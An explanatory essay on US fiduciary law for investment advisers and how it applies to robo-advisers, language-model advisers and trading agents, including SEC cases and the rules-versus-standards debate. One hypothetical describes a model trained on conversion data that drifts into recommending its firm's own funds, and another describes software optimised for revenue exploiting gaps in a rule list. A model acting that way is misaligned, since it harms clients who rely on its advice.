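# Fiduciary duty as a standard for AI financial advisers: the SEC's principles-based approach

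## Investment advisers and their duty under US law

In the United States, an investment adviser is, roughly, a person or firm paid to give advice about securities, such as stocks, bonds and funds. Federal law treats the adviser as a fiduciary, someone who looks after another person's affairs and must put that person's interest ahead of their own. Trustees, lawyers and company directors are also fiduciaries. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets, enforces the duty against advisers, including firms whose advice comes from software.

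The duty rests on the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 (the Advisers Act), which does not define it. Courts and the SEC developed it over several decades from a short antifraud provision.

### Clients, advisers and brokers

Lawyers and economists call the client the principal, whose money and goals are at stake, and the adviser the agent, who acts on the client's behalf. (In computing, "agent" also means a program that takes actions by itself, a sense used below.) People hire advisers because advisers know things they don't, and the same gap in knowledge makes it hard for them to check the work. A client who looks only at the account balance may well fire a good adviser, because a sensible portfolio can lose a fifth of its value in a bad year while a reckless one doubles.

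An adviser's financial interests can conflict with the client's. Suppose a client has $300,000 with an adviser who charges 1% a year, and asks whether to withdraw $100,000 to pay off a mortgage. If the answer is yes, the adviser's income from the account drops from $3,000 a year to $2,000. An adviser who collects commissions from fund companies may be tempted to recommend whichever fund pays the most. A flat fee avoids both problems but rewards doing as little work as possible. No payment method fully aligns the adviser's interests with the client's, and a contract can't list the right answer to every question a client might ask.

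Fiduciary law addresses the problem differently, by requiring the agent to take on the principal's aims. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), or 2019 Interpretation, quotes the legal scholar Arthur Laby in describing this duty, which requires the adviser "to adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends".

US law treats brokers and advisers as separate professions, though customers may not notice the difference. A broker buys and sells securities for customers and traditionally earns a commission on each trade. Brokers also recommend securities, and many firms do business as both broker and adviser. A broker who recommends a security to a retail customer must follow Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule from 2019. That obligation applies to the recommendation, while an adviser's fiduciary duty covers the whole relationship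 with the client, including months in which the adviser recommends nothing. The SEC defends having separate rules by arguing that investors benefit from a choice of relationships, services and ways to pay. The argument has some merit, since a person who buys one fund and holds it for twenty years may do better to pay a single commission than 1% every year.

### Three kinds of automated advice

Robo-advisers are the most familiar kind. Clients fill in an online questionnaire about their age, income, savings, when they will need the money and how they would feel about a sharp fall in the market. Software converts the answers into a risk score and uses it to select one of a few ready-made portfolios, usually of low-cost index funds. It then buys the funds and periodically rebalances, selling some of what has grown beyond its planned share and buying more of what has shrunk. People at the firm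 wrote the questions and scoring rules and designed the portfolios, so identical answers normally lead to identical portfolios, and an outsider with access to the rules can check them line by line.

A large language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to produce new text, gives advice with much less structure. A user can ask it in plain words whether to sell shares granted by an employer, and add whatever details come to mind. No one has written rules that lead from the user's facts to a recommendation. The answer can change with the wording of the question, or between two attempts at the same question. The conversation may bring out facts that no questionnaire asks about, such as a coming divorce, but it may also miss $30,000 of credit card debt that a questionnaire would have caught.

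A trading agent is a language model that a developer has connected to a brokerage account, so that it can look up prices, place orders and move money under a general instruction such as "keep a year of expenses in cash and invest the rest". Unlike a robo-adviser, which trades within portfolios that people fixed beforehand, an agent can choose what to buy. A client can ignore a bad answer from a model that only answers questions, but may not learn of an agent's advice until the trade is complete.

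The term "AI adviser" can describe either a model that converses or an agent that trades, but the legal adviser is whoever meets the statutory definition, which will usually be a firm. A White House executive order of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Hunter (2026) notes in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* that the SEC's examiners therefore use that term throughout their latest list of priorities.

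### How a ban on fraud became a fiduciary duty

Section 206(1) of the Advisers Act forbids an adviser "to employ any device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" a client or prospective client. Paragraph (2) forbids any practice "which operates as a fraud or deceit" on either. Paragraph (3) requires advisers who trade with their own clients to disclose this in writing and obtain the client's consent. Paragraph (4), which Congress added in 1960, lets the SEC define fraudulent practices by rule. None of the four paragraphs contains a general requirement to serve the client's best interest.

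The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 as reflecting a fiduciary duty in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). The defendant published a monthly investment report for about 5,000 subscribers, who each paid $18 a year. The firm engaged in what traders call scalping. On six occasions between March and November 1960, it bought shares in a company and then recommended them to its readers as a long-term investment. The price and trading volume rose within a few days of each report, and the firm sold its shares at a profit. It did not tell its subscribers about these trades.

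The SEC sought a preliminary injunction, a court order that would make the firm disclose such trades to its readers in future. It did not ask for the money back or for an end to the trading. The district court refused the injunction. It read "fraud" and "deceit" in their technical sense and found no proof that the firm had meant to hurt its clients or that they had lost anything. The court of appeals agreed by five votes to four, noting that nobody had shown the advice to be unsound. In a letter from the Office of the Solicitor General (1962), Archibald Cox, the government's chief advocate, told the SEC's chairman that he would file a petition "against my better judgment, if the Commission insists".

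The SEC won *Capital Gains*, with only Justice Harlan dissenting. Justice Goldberg's opinion draws on the history of the Investment Advisers Act and of fraud.

Before Congress passed the Act, the SEC studied the advisory business at length, and advisers told it that bias need not be deliberate. One leading adviser would have emphasized subconscious motives. Goldberg concluded that Congress had wanted "to eliminate, or at least to expose, all conflicts of interest" that might sway an adviser "consciously or unconsciously". Requiring proof of bad intent would have defeated that purpose, since an adviser can shade advice toward personal profit and still sincerely believe it. The publisher's argument that its advice was honest therefore failed. Whatever it believed, it had a reason to favor short-term price jumps over long-term growth, and its readers could not allow for a motive they did not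 know about.

The lower courts had taken their definition of fraud from damages suits between strangers dealing at arm's length, in which a plaintiff traditionally had to prove intent and injury. Courts of equity, the branch of the old English system that dealt with trusts and other relationships of confidence, had always used the word more broadly, for any failure to meet the standard a fiduciary owed. They had also declined to define it exactly. Goldberg's opinion quotes a 1759 letter in which Lord Hardwicke warned that if equity set fixed limits to fraud, its jurisdiction would be "perpetually eluded by new schemes". Goldberg applied the broad meaning because an adviser is a fiduciary and the SEC was asking for a court order, not damages.

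The decision is narrower than often assumed. The Court required advisers to disclose one practice and expressly left open whether they must stop trading in the shares they recommend. Its much-quoted line about the "delicate fiduciary nature" of the advisory relationship came from a treatise on securities regulation. The Court did not state outright that section 206 establishes federal fiduciary standards until its opinions of 1977 and 1979. Together, these decisions support a duty to be open about conflicts of interest, but it is more doubtful that they support a duty to give *good* advice. The law firm Dechert raised that doubt when the SEC asked for comments on its interpretation in 2018. Most other commenters accepted that the duty has both parts, and the SEC has kept to that position.

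An adviser's fiduciary duty has two parts, care and loyalty. The duty of care requires the adviser to give advice in the client's best interest, judged by the client's own objectives. The adviser must also seek the best available terms when carrying out trades and monitor the client's investments as far as the relationship calls for it. The duty of loyalty forbids the adviser to put its own interest ahead of the client's. The adviser must either remove a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

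### Intent, negligence and software

Courts require different levels of fault under paragraphs (1) and (2) of section 206, despite their similar wording. To prove a violation of 206(1), the SEC must show scienter, which means an intent to deceive or, as courts generally accept, extreme recklessness. For 206(2), it need only show negligence, which means a failure to take the care that a reasonable adviser would have taken. The SEC cites appeals court decisions for this, including *SEC v. Steadman* (1992), in which the court wrote that a violation may rest on "simple negligence". The statute's wording supports the distinction, because to *employ* a scheme suggests a plan, while a practice can *operate* as a deceit without one.

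With human advisers, the difference mostly affects how hard a case is to prove and how severe the penalty will be, but with software it can decide whether there is a case at all. Scienter is a state of mind, and a program has none that a court would recognise. Suppose a firm trains its language model partly on which conversations end with the customer investing. The firm's own funds are the easiest to buy in its app, so conversations about them lead to investments more often, and the model gradually learns to recommend them over other funds. No engineer or manager intended or approved this. Under 206(1), the SEC would have to find a person at the firm who knew about the bias or ignored an obvious danger of it. Under 206(2), it could make the more tractable argument that a careful firm would have tested for the bias and then fixed it or told its clients.

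Section 206(2) still requires fault, since negligence is a form of fault. A firm that tested its model thoroughly but missed the tilt has a real defence, even though its clients got skewed advice. *Capital Gains* does not settle the case of an accident on its facts, because the Court remarked in a footnote that the publisher's silence had been purposeful. Later courts applied 206(2) to plain carelessness. Section 206(1) can also become relevant during the life of a product, if the firm's own tests show that the model favours house funds and the firm leaves it running, because someone then knows about the tilt. Software firms tend to keep records of their tests, so this knowledge may be easier to document than a human adviser's private motives.

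### What clients can recover

A client harmed by an adviser's breach of duty cannot sue for the loss under the Advisers Act. The U.S. Supreme Court held this by five votes to four in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors, Inc. v. Lewis* (1979).

Lewis, a shareholder in a real estate investment trust, alleged that the trust's adviser had broken the Act by charging grossly excessive fees, having the trust buy inferior securities from an affiliate of the adviser, and steering profitable opportunities to other companies in the same group. These would be clear breaches of loyalty, but the majority held that section 206 gives clients no right to damages. Congress had written express rights to damages into the other securities laws of the period, so it knew how to create one when it wanted to. It had instead provided for section 206 to be enforced through criminal prosecution for willful violations, SEC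 suits for injunctions, and administrative sanctions.

The majority did find one remedy for clients in section 215, which voids any contract whose making or performance violates the Act. A client can sue to cancel the advisory contract and recover what they paid under it, less the value of what the adviser provided. The Court added in a footnote that this does not include any fall in the value of the client's investments. If a client with $50,000 under management pays a 1% annual fee and loses $20,000 in a year on disloyal advice, the most they can recover under the Act is that year's $500 fee, and a court may reduce that. An automated service charging 0.25% would owe at most $125.

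Justice White, writing for the four dissenters, found this result anomalous, and it is hard to disagree. Every federal court of appeals to consider the question had allowed damages. Section 206 closely resembles the general antifraud rule for securities trading, under which courts let injured investors sue for their losses. The SEC had also argued on the client's side. But the majority focused on what Congress had intended in 1940, and the dissent's position on that question is hard to reconcile with the Act's omission of any damages remedy.

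Clients may also have claims under other laws. State law imposes its own duties on advisers, as does the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal statute on workplace pensions, under which a fiduciary who breaches its duties must make good the plan's losses. The SEC notes that these standards may differ from the one it enforces, so a firm that complies with the Advisers Act may still breach another law. *Transamerica* left enforcement of the Advisers Act duty almost entirely to the government. Judges therefore lack the private damages suits that they use to develop detailed law in other fields, and it has been largely up to the SEC to explain what the duty requires.

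## Why the SEC kept principles instead of writing rules

The SEC set out its view of the fiduciary duty in its 2019 Interpretation but declined to make it a rule, though several commenters had asked for one. This choice matters more for software than for the human advisers the SEC mostly had in mind, because a program repeats its makers' misreading of a vague duty with every client it has, while a human adviser who misreads the duty harms a few dozen.

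### From proposal to interpretation

On April 18, 2018, the SEC proposed Regulation Best Interest for brokers and published a draft interpretation of the duty that advisers already owed. It wanted a single release that reaffirmed, and in places clarified, principles scattered across court opinions and its own earlier statements. The SEC received more than 150 letters in response.

Commenters disagreed about what the SEC should do with its draft. Dechert wanted the SEC to withdraw it and rely on existing law, arguing that no general statement could fit every advisory arrangement. The association of state securities regulators called the draft a "useful resource". Others wanted the SEC to codify it as a binding rule in the Code of Federal Regulations. These included AARP, which lobbies for older Americans; the Financial Planning Coalition; an association of investors in private funds; and Financial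 Engines, a firm that used software to manage workplace retirement accounts.

The SEC declined to write the duty into a rule and explained why in a single paragraph. Advisers and clients had long dealt with each other under fiduciary principles that no statute or rule spelled out in detail, and the SEC wanted this to continue. It said that a broad standard let advisers meet their duty "in the context of their specific services", and that rule text was "not necessary" to restate the duty.

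Advisers' services vary widely. Some clients pay once for a financial plan, while others pay a yearly percentage for ongoing portfolio management. Clients include households with little investing experience and funds whose contracts limit the adviser to, for example, bonds of a certain credit quality and maturity. At the end of 2018, 13,299 advisers were registered with the SEC, with about 41 million client accounts among them. A rule requiring them all to review every account monthly would be sensible for ongoing management but would make no sense for a one-time plan.

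This is a good argument against a detailed rule, but AARP and the other commenters had asked the SEC to codify its own draft, which was already a set of principles. A sentence requiring advisers to serve the client's best interest is just as flexible in the Code of Federal Regulations as in an interpretive release. The SEC conflated whether a norm binds as a regulation with how specific it is. An agency can write a binding regulation as an enumerated rule, which lists in advance the acts the law requires or forbids, or as a principles-based standard, which states a general aim and leaves its application to the facts of each case.

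The SEC did write rules for brokers in June 2019. A broker satisfies Regulation Best Interest by meeting four obligations, on disclosure, care, conflicts of interest and compliance. Part of the conflict obligation is specific, requiring firms to eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses tied to selling specific securities within a limited period. But the care obligation requires reasonable diligence, care and skill, which is about as open-ended as anything in the 2019 Interpretation.

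### What the Interpretation can and cannot do

The SEC had the power to write a rule for advisers. As the law firm Morgan Lewis points out, section 206(4) of the Advisers Act lets it define fraudulent practices, and section 211(g), which Congress added in 2010, lets it adopt a best-interest standard. Because the SEC used neither, it cannot charge a firm with violating the 2019 Interpretation itself. It has to prove a violation of section 206(1) or 206(2), and a court may decide that those paragraphs require less than the SEC believes.

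The SEC maintains that the release creates no new legal obligations, so it gave advisers no time to adjust. The release took effect when the Federal Register published it on July 12, 2019, while brokers had until June 30, 2020 to comply with Regulation Best Interest. Morgan Lewis doubted that the release only restated the law, citing its overarching best-interest obligation and its extension of the duty to advice about which type of account to open. For any adviser who had understood the duty to require less, the release is hard to distinguish from a new obligation. The SEC itself allowed that there might be some such advisers, though it thought they were few and had no data to identify them.

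In 1994 the SEC proposed a rule that would have required advisers to make only suitable recommendations, but it never adopted the rule. Two fund industry associations argued in 2018 that advisers were therefore under no express suitability standard. The SEC replied that the rule would only have codified an existing duty. It said it cited the 1994 release to show how long it had held this view, not as the source of the duty. The reply is coherent, since an agency can decline to codify a duty without abolishing it. Still, an adviser trying to learn the law in 2018 had to treat a proposed rule the SEC never adopted as evidence of what the law already required.

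### What rules and standards cost

The economic case for choosing rules or standards comes largely from the legal scholar Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. A rule takes more work to create, because someone has to study the problem in advance, but a standard takes more work to use. Everyone who wants to comply with a standard must work out how it will be interpreted, and a judge must repeat that work if there is a dispute. Rules therefore save work overall when the same situation comes up often.

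In symbols, suppose a rule costs *R* to create and *r* each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs *S* to create and *s* to apply. Over *N* cases, the rule is cheaper when

*N* × (*s* − *r*) > *R* − *S*.

If a rule costs $2 million to write and $50 per case to apply, and a standard costs $200,000 to write and $500 per case to apply, the rule is cheaper overall after 4,000 cases. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires, which also favors rules.

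Investment advice covers 41 million accounts, but *N* counts only the cases that one rule can decide correctly, and clients differ in ways that change the right answer. For example, a rule that advisers must always recommend the cheapest fund would be easy to check, but it would serve some clients badly. If a firm's cheapest fund is a stock index fund charging 0.03% a year, it may be ideal for a 30-year-old saving for retirement. A 64-year-old with $60,000 set aside to buy a house next spring would be much better off in a money market fund charging 0.2%. The money market fund would cost about $100 more over a year, while a 20% fall in stocks would cost $12,000. The SEC rejects the cheapest-fund rule, and an adviser who followed it without considering anything else would breach the duty of care.

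Some of this criticism applies only to crude rules. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A drafter could fix the cheapest-fund rule by limiting it to funds with the same investments and the same risk, then adding exceptions for taxes and exit charges. But each fix makes the rule more work to write, and each clause then applies to fewer cases.

A rule requiring advisers to choose the cheapest mutual fund share class available to the client would rarely give the wrong result. Funds often sell the same portfolio in several classes that differ only in their fees, part of which may go to the adviser's firm. Morgan Lewis concedes that an adviser would find it difficult to justify a more expensive class when nothing else differs. Because this choice also comes up constantly, Kaplow's reasoning supports a specific rule here, but the 2019 Interpretation does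 not include one.

In *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993), Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel offer a theory specific to fiduciaries, whereas Kaplow's covers laws of every kind. They treat the duty as a substitute for a contract that nobody could write in full. A client and an adviser could not agree in advance on what the adviser should do in every situation, such as when the client loses a job, inherits a house or divorces, or when Congress changes the tax on dividends. The law instead supplies a general duty, and a court later asks what the two would have agreed to if they had considered the situation. The SEC cites the article for the related point that the threat of liability discourages advisers from profiting at a client's expense.

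The theory fits advice to households well. It also explains why the duty requires less of an adviser whose contract with a fund already sets out the limits of the job. It is less able to explain why the SEC will not let clients waive the duty altogether, since people can usually contract out of terms that exist only to fill gaps. In *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, Sitkoff (2014) identifies this as a standing problem for committed contract theorists. He argues that the mandatory core protects people from giving up more than they realize and keeps fiduciary relationships clearly distinct from other kinds. The protective argument is convincing for a family with a retirement account but weaker for a hedge fund with its own lawyers, which the ban also covers.

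### The rules that surround the principles

Sitkoff also observes that fiduciary law always supplements the broad duties of care and loyalty with specific rules for recurring situations, and that this mixture gets some of the benefits of both forms. The law of investment advisers follows this pattern. Advisers register on Form ADV, which includes a brochure that they must give each client before or when they sign a contract. The brochure must describe the firm's methods, the material risks of its main strategies and certain conflicts of interest. Other rules require written compliance procedures and specify which records a firm must keep.

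These rules set a minimum. According to the form's instructions, advisers may have to disclose more than the form requires because they are fiduciaries, so a firm can complete every item correctly and still breach its duty.

The SEC's current leadership is cutting back the detailed rules. On September 3, 2026, it proposed to rescind the pay-to-play rule, which can bar an adviser from paid work for a government client for two years after a political contribution to certain officials or candidates. According to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule on Political Contributions*, the SEC now considers the rule "burdensome, complex", unclear, and in effect a form of strict liability (liability without fault). Simpson Thacher's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Pay-to-Play Rule* (2026) reports that Chairman Paul Atkins had earlier called it "a trap for the unwary". If the SEC is right, the rule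 is as rigid as an enumerated rule but lacks the clarity that is supposed to compensate for that rigidity.

The SEC is unlikely to write a new rulebook for advisers soon. K&L Gates' *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda* (2026) found that the SEC had labeled every item on its investment management agenda "deregulatory". The 2019 Interpretation remains in use. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reported that an SEC division director cited it in a speech on how advisers should vote their clients' shares. He did not want advisers to treat voting as a "rote box checking exercise".

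### Notice, enforcement and the courts

People subject to a standard may not know what it requires until they have broken it. In the 1990s Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, and the state's supreme court struck the law down because it gave drivers too little notice. The legal scholar John McGinnis describes the case in *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, published in Law & Liberty. Advisers are better placed than drivers because they can pay a lawyer to study decades of cases and releases, ask the SEC's staff for a view before acting, or disclose more to their clients.

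That defense is weaker for a new technology, because most of the existing examples concern people. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked Atkins to explain how the SEC views advice from AI agents, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. In October 2026, The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* reported that the agency's investment management director had told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI. A firm about to launch a trading agent must guess how the old examples apply.

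Uncertainty about what the law requires can encourage compliance when a government lacks the capacity to enforce all its laws. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) models this situation. When the government ignores clear violations of a rule, people learn that it lacks the capacity to act, and some of them start breaking the rule. When it takes no action under a standard, they can't tell whether it was unable to act or thought the conduct lawful, so they may go on complying. The model suits advisers' fiduciary duty because enforcement depends almost entirely on the SEC. But the same uncertainty may also lead a cautious firm to hold back lawful and useful services.

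Critics also complain that the SEC makes law by enforcement, defining the standard case by case against firms that had no warning. Their best example is share classes. Morgan Lewis notes that the SEC had settled a number of cases charging that advisers failed to seek best execution when they chose share classes, and that the 2019 release again gave no affirmative guidance on the subject. A settlement doesn't test the SEC's legal theory, because the firm pays to avoid litigating it, and there are no private damages suits to test it instead.

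Written rules would help less than the critics suppose. The SEC's recordkeeping rule is detailed, yet Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda* describes numerous settlements that rested on an "expansive interpretation" of which records it covers, including text messages. More litigation might not bring clarity either. *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules* (Bernstein, 2025) argues that lower courts often reach inconsistent results when they apply standards made by the Supreme Court, and the adviser's duty is one such standard. Neither point answers the complaint about share classes, which the SEC could have addressed in one sentence but did not.

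A newer objection is that the SEC's views may now carry less weight in court. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, especially if the agency has long held the same view.

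*Loper Bright*, which ended *Chevron* deference, has a limited effect on the 2019 Interpretation, because courts had seldom given that deference to interpretive releases and the core of the duty comes from Supreme Court decisions. The parts that rest mainly on the SEC's past statements, such as how often an adviser must monitor an account, are more open to challenge. A rule under section 206(4) would have a firmer legal basis, because under *Loper Bright* Congress may still delegate to an agency the power to define a term. Even so, in June 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down a package of SEC rules for private fund advisers, finding that the Advisers Act did not authorize them.

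### Does automation change the balance?

A human adviser may see a hundred clients, but a robo-adviser can ask a million people the same questions. Under Kaplow's analysis, such a large number of similar cases should favor rules over standards.

A firm that advises a million clients through one system does not have to interpret the fiduciary standard separately for each client. Suppose it spends $500,000 on lawyers and testing to settle what the duty requires of its questionnaire and portfolios. That comes to 50 cents a client, which is the most an SEC rule could save. The firm then writes its answer into its software, so a robo-adviser's scoring table is a set of detailed rules that the firm has drafted to meet the SEC's standard.

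The choice is partly about who should write the rules. The firm knows its products and can correct a mistake within days, but it also profits from where it draws the lines. The SEC has no such interest, but it is slower. It took almost fourteen months to finalize its draft interpretation, which involved no rule text. Sheldon Mills, who led a review of AI for the UK's financial regulator, counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. A rule written around the behavior of one generation of models may go out of date before its benefits justify its cost. The SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in predictive technology in 2023 and later withdrew it.

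Language models also make the cases less alike, since each conversation can bring in facts that a questionnaire leaves out. If a firm optimizes software for revenue within a fixed list of prohibitions, the software will tend to find whatever the list omits, even if nobody intends it to. Lord Hardwicke's worry that fraudsters would elude fixed definitions therefore applies to an optimizer that has no intentions. John Nay, who studies law and AI, favors teaching AI systems standards because they carry over to situations that nobody foresaw.

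Automation strengthens the case for rules most in enforcement. An examiner could check a million logged recommendations against a share-class rule overnight. Judging whether each of a million conversations served the client's best interest is far harder, and an examiner would have to rely on samples or on another model. Enumerated rules therefore look worthwhile for narrow questions with a clear answer, such as which share class to buy or whether a trading agent exceeded the limit its client set, but automation does not justify them for the rest of an adviser's work.

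In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett (2015) think that machines could make the choice between rules and standards obsolete. They imagine lawmakers stating a goal and machines translating it into a vast catalog of simple commands, called micro-directives, one for every situation. A driver with a duty to drive reasonably would see an exact speed on the dashboard, adjusted for rain and traffic. An adviser, human or AI, would likewise receive a specific instruction for each client before giving advice. The instruction would be as clear as a rule and as well fitted to the facts as a standard.

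In a Law & Liberty essay, McGinnis draws a more modest conclusion from the same technology. If software can predict how a court would apply a standard, people get the notice that Montana's drivers lacked, and the main disadvantage of standards shrinks. This is plausible where courts have decided thousands of similar cases, but much less so for advisers, because the SEC settles many of its cases. A model trained on those settlements would reflect which cases the SEC chose to bring rather than how a court would rule.

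A machine must also be given a precise goal before it can issue micro-directives. If the goal were to minimize fees, it would reproduce the cheapest-fund rule for every client in the country. "The client's best interest" is the right goal, but it is not precise. Someone would have to decide how much risk of running out of money at 90 a client should accept for a better standard of living at 70, and clients disagree about that. Endicott and Yeung (2021) object on principle that letting computers personalize law without restraint is incompatible with the agency that a state owes its citizens and should keep for itself. Financial advice also raises a conflict of interest, because the firm best able to build the catalog of directives would often be the one selling the funds.

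Weber (2023) describes legal futurists who expect prediction to yield completely specified laws and contracts. Easterbrook and Fischel justify fiduciary duty as a way to fill gaps in contracts, and these contracts would have none. But clients would still be unable to tell whether the other party had written the contract fairly.

### The British comparison

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) faced the same choice in 2026 and also relied on existing broad duties. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and concluded that the regulatory framework "remains sound". Firms and other respondents wanted clarity about how to apply that framework rather than a different one, and Mills advised against a "rush to write rules". The FCA said it would publish examples of good and poor practice with AI later that year.

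The most relevant of those duties is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Mills finds it easy to apply while AI only supports human decisions, but harder as systems begin to act by themselves. A customer who consented once may not have meaningfully agreed to thousands of small decisions over the following year, and may suffer a loss before noticing any of them. Mills recommends that the FCA watch for this and adapt its guidance as firms and customers delegate more.

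The Consumer Duty is not a fiduciary duty, but it is a broad principle in the FCA's binding rulebook. AARP and its allies asked the SEC for much the same kind of rule in 2018, but the SEC did not give advisers' clients one.

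## When advice from an AI system brings the duty into play

Only an investment adviser owes the duty under section 206, so the duty protects people who take advice from an AI system only if someone behind the system meets Congress's 1940 definition of an investment adviser. The duty does not depend on registration. The SEC notes in its 2019 Interpretation that section 206 also applies to advisers who are exempt from registering, and a firm that fails to register when it should owes the duty too.

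### The definition and its exclusions

Section 202(a)(11) of the Advisers Act defines an investment adviser as a person who, for compensation, engages in the business of advising others about the value of securities or about whether to invest in, buy or sell them. Law firms, including Debevoise in *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), commonly split this definition into elements, and a person must meet every one to be an adviser. SEC staff explained how they read the elements in a 1987 release on financial planners, which lawyers still use.

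Staff read "compensation" to mean any economic benefit. The adviser does not have to charge separately for advice, and the benefit can come from someone other than the person advised. So a planner who charges nothing for a financial plan but earns commissions on the products in it gives advice for compensation.

Staff also read "advising others about securities" broadly. Discussing whether securities in general are a better investment than, say, gold qualifies. Advice on paying off a credit card does not, because it is not about securities.

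The phrase "engages in the business" excludes most of those who fall outside the definition of an investment adviser. A person meets this requirement by claiming to be an investment adviser, by charging a distinct fee for advice, or by giving specific advice on more than rare, isolated occasions. Advice is specific if it names a security or a category of securities, or if it assigns percentages to types of fund. "Put 60% in a stock fund and 40% in a bond fund" is specific, but a general suggestion to divide savings among securities, life insurance and tangible assets is not.

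Congress then excluded several groups from the definition, including banks, as well as lawyers and accountants whose investment advice is solely incidental to their profession. The exclusions that matter most for software are for publishers and brokers. The definition covers neither publishers of a "bona fide" newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation", nor brokers whose advice is solely incidental to their brokerage business and who receive no special compensation for it.

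### Can software be a fiduciary?

The Act defines a "person" as a natural person or a company, so a language model can't be an investment adviser. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, likewise does not treat a program as anyone's agent, because "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The duty falls on whoever offers the advice to clients, usually a firm. The SEC's 2019 Interpretation states that it applies to automated advisers.

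Critics have questioned whether a firm can fulfill the duty through software alone. In *Robo-Advisors: A Closer Look* (2015), Melanie Fein, a banking lawyer, examined the user agreements of three leading robo-advisers. She concluded that the services did not live up to claims that they gave personal advice and met a high fiduciary standard. In April 2016 the Massachusetts securities regulator went further and wrote that fully automated advisers, as then structured, "may be inherently unable" to carry out a state-registered adviser's fiduciary obligations.

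Megan Ji responded to this criticism in *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?*, published in the Columbia Law Review in 2017. Drawing on the common law and earlier readings of the Advisers Act, she argued that a firm can automate its advice and still exercise the necessary care. She thought regulators should worry more about loyalty, since a firm can build its existing conflicts of interest into an algorithm.

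Ji has the stronger legal argument, and the SEC's 2019 position is consistent with it. Fein shows that three firms wrote contracts that promised clients rather little, but that doesn't mean software could never do more. Fein is right, though, that the label "fiduciary" reveals little about how much a service does for its clients.

Both authors wrote about questionnaires and fixed scoring rules, but a language model can generate a follow-up question when an answer looks odd, which weakens the Massachusetts objection. However, a firm can't read through a model before launch as it can a scoring table, so it may find it harder to show that it took care.

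It is also more practical to keep the duty on firms, because a program has no money to pay a penalty and no license to lose. If the law made the program the fiduciary, its owner could blame the program. In *Remarks To The American Bar Association's Federal Regulation Of Securities Committee*, Brian Daly (2025), who heads the SEC's investment management division, nevertheless asked, "When will the AI Agent itself need to be registered?" Under the Act's present wording, the answer appears to be never. A more useful question is which company has to register because of what its agent does.

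### Newsletters and automatic trading

The publisher exclusion is the most promising defense for a company whose software gives investment advice to the public. Its limits come mainly from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Lowe v. SEC*.

Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory firm. He was convicted of several offenses, including misappropriating a client's funds, and in 1981 the SEC revoked the firm's registration and barred him from working with any investment adviser. Lowe went on publishing investment newsletters for thousands of subscribers, and the SEC sued to stop him. The district court let him keep publishing but prohibited him from giving subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person. The appeals court ruled for the SEC on the newsletters as well.

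All eight justices who took part voted for Lowe. Justice Stevens, writing for five of them, held that the newsletters fell within the publisher exclusion. He read Congress as worried about advisers who deal with clients personally and can abuse their trust, a danger he did not see in publications sold on the open market. As long as Lowe's communications stayed "entirely impersonal" and did not develop into the kind of person-to-person relationships advisers have with clients, he was presumptively a publisher. Stevens also read the statute's term "bona fide" to mean that a publication offers disinterested commentary, and "regular" circulation to mean that it does not time its issues to particular market events.

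Justice White and two colleagues thought that Lowe *was* an investment adviser under the Act, but that the First Amendment prevented the government from stopping his newsletters. White's constitutional line was close to the one the majority found in the Act. In his view, the government may license a professional who exercises judgment for a particular person whose circumstances the professional knows, but not someone who only addresses the public.

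*Lowe* is hard to reconcile with *Capital Gains*, in which the publisher also sold the same report to thousands of strangers. The best explanation is that a publisher who secretly trades on its own recommendations isn't offering disinterested commentary, and so isn't bona fide. On that reading, a company can lose the exclusion either by making its advice personal or by having a hidden stake in it.

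In 2006, the SEC issued an order against Weiss Research, a newsletter publisher that had added automatic trading. Subscribers to some of its services could authorize a broker to carry out the firm's recommendations in their accounts. When Weiss Research issued a trade alert, the broker bought or sold without waiting for the subscriber to read it. The SEC found that this arrangement took the firm outside the publisher exclusion and that the firm had acted as an unregistered adviser.

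Every Weiss subscriber could have received the same recommendation, so the advice was no more personal than Lowe's. But Weiss subscribers had agreed in advance to have the recommendations followed, while Lowe's readers had to decide each time whether to act. Weiss Research settled, so no court tested the SEC's reasoning. In *SEC v. Terry's Tips* (2006), however, a federal judge in Vermont had already refused to dismiss similar charges against an options newsletter that offered automatic trading.

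The SEC left the boundary unclear in its 2019 Interpretation. It acknowledged in a footnote that many advisers give impersonal advice, which its rules describe as advice that does not purport to meet the needs of specific people or accounts. But it said the Interpretation does not address how far the Advisers Act applies to such advice.

### A registered robo-adviser

A registered robo-adviser is the easiest case. The firm charges for managing portfolios of securities, tells the public that this is its business, and tailors its selections to each client's answers to its questions. It owes a fiduciary duty even if a client never speaks to an employee.

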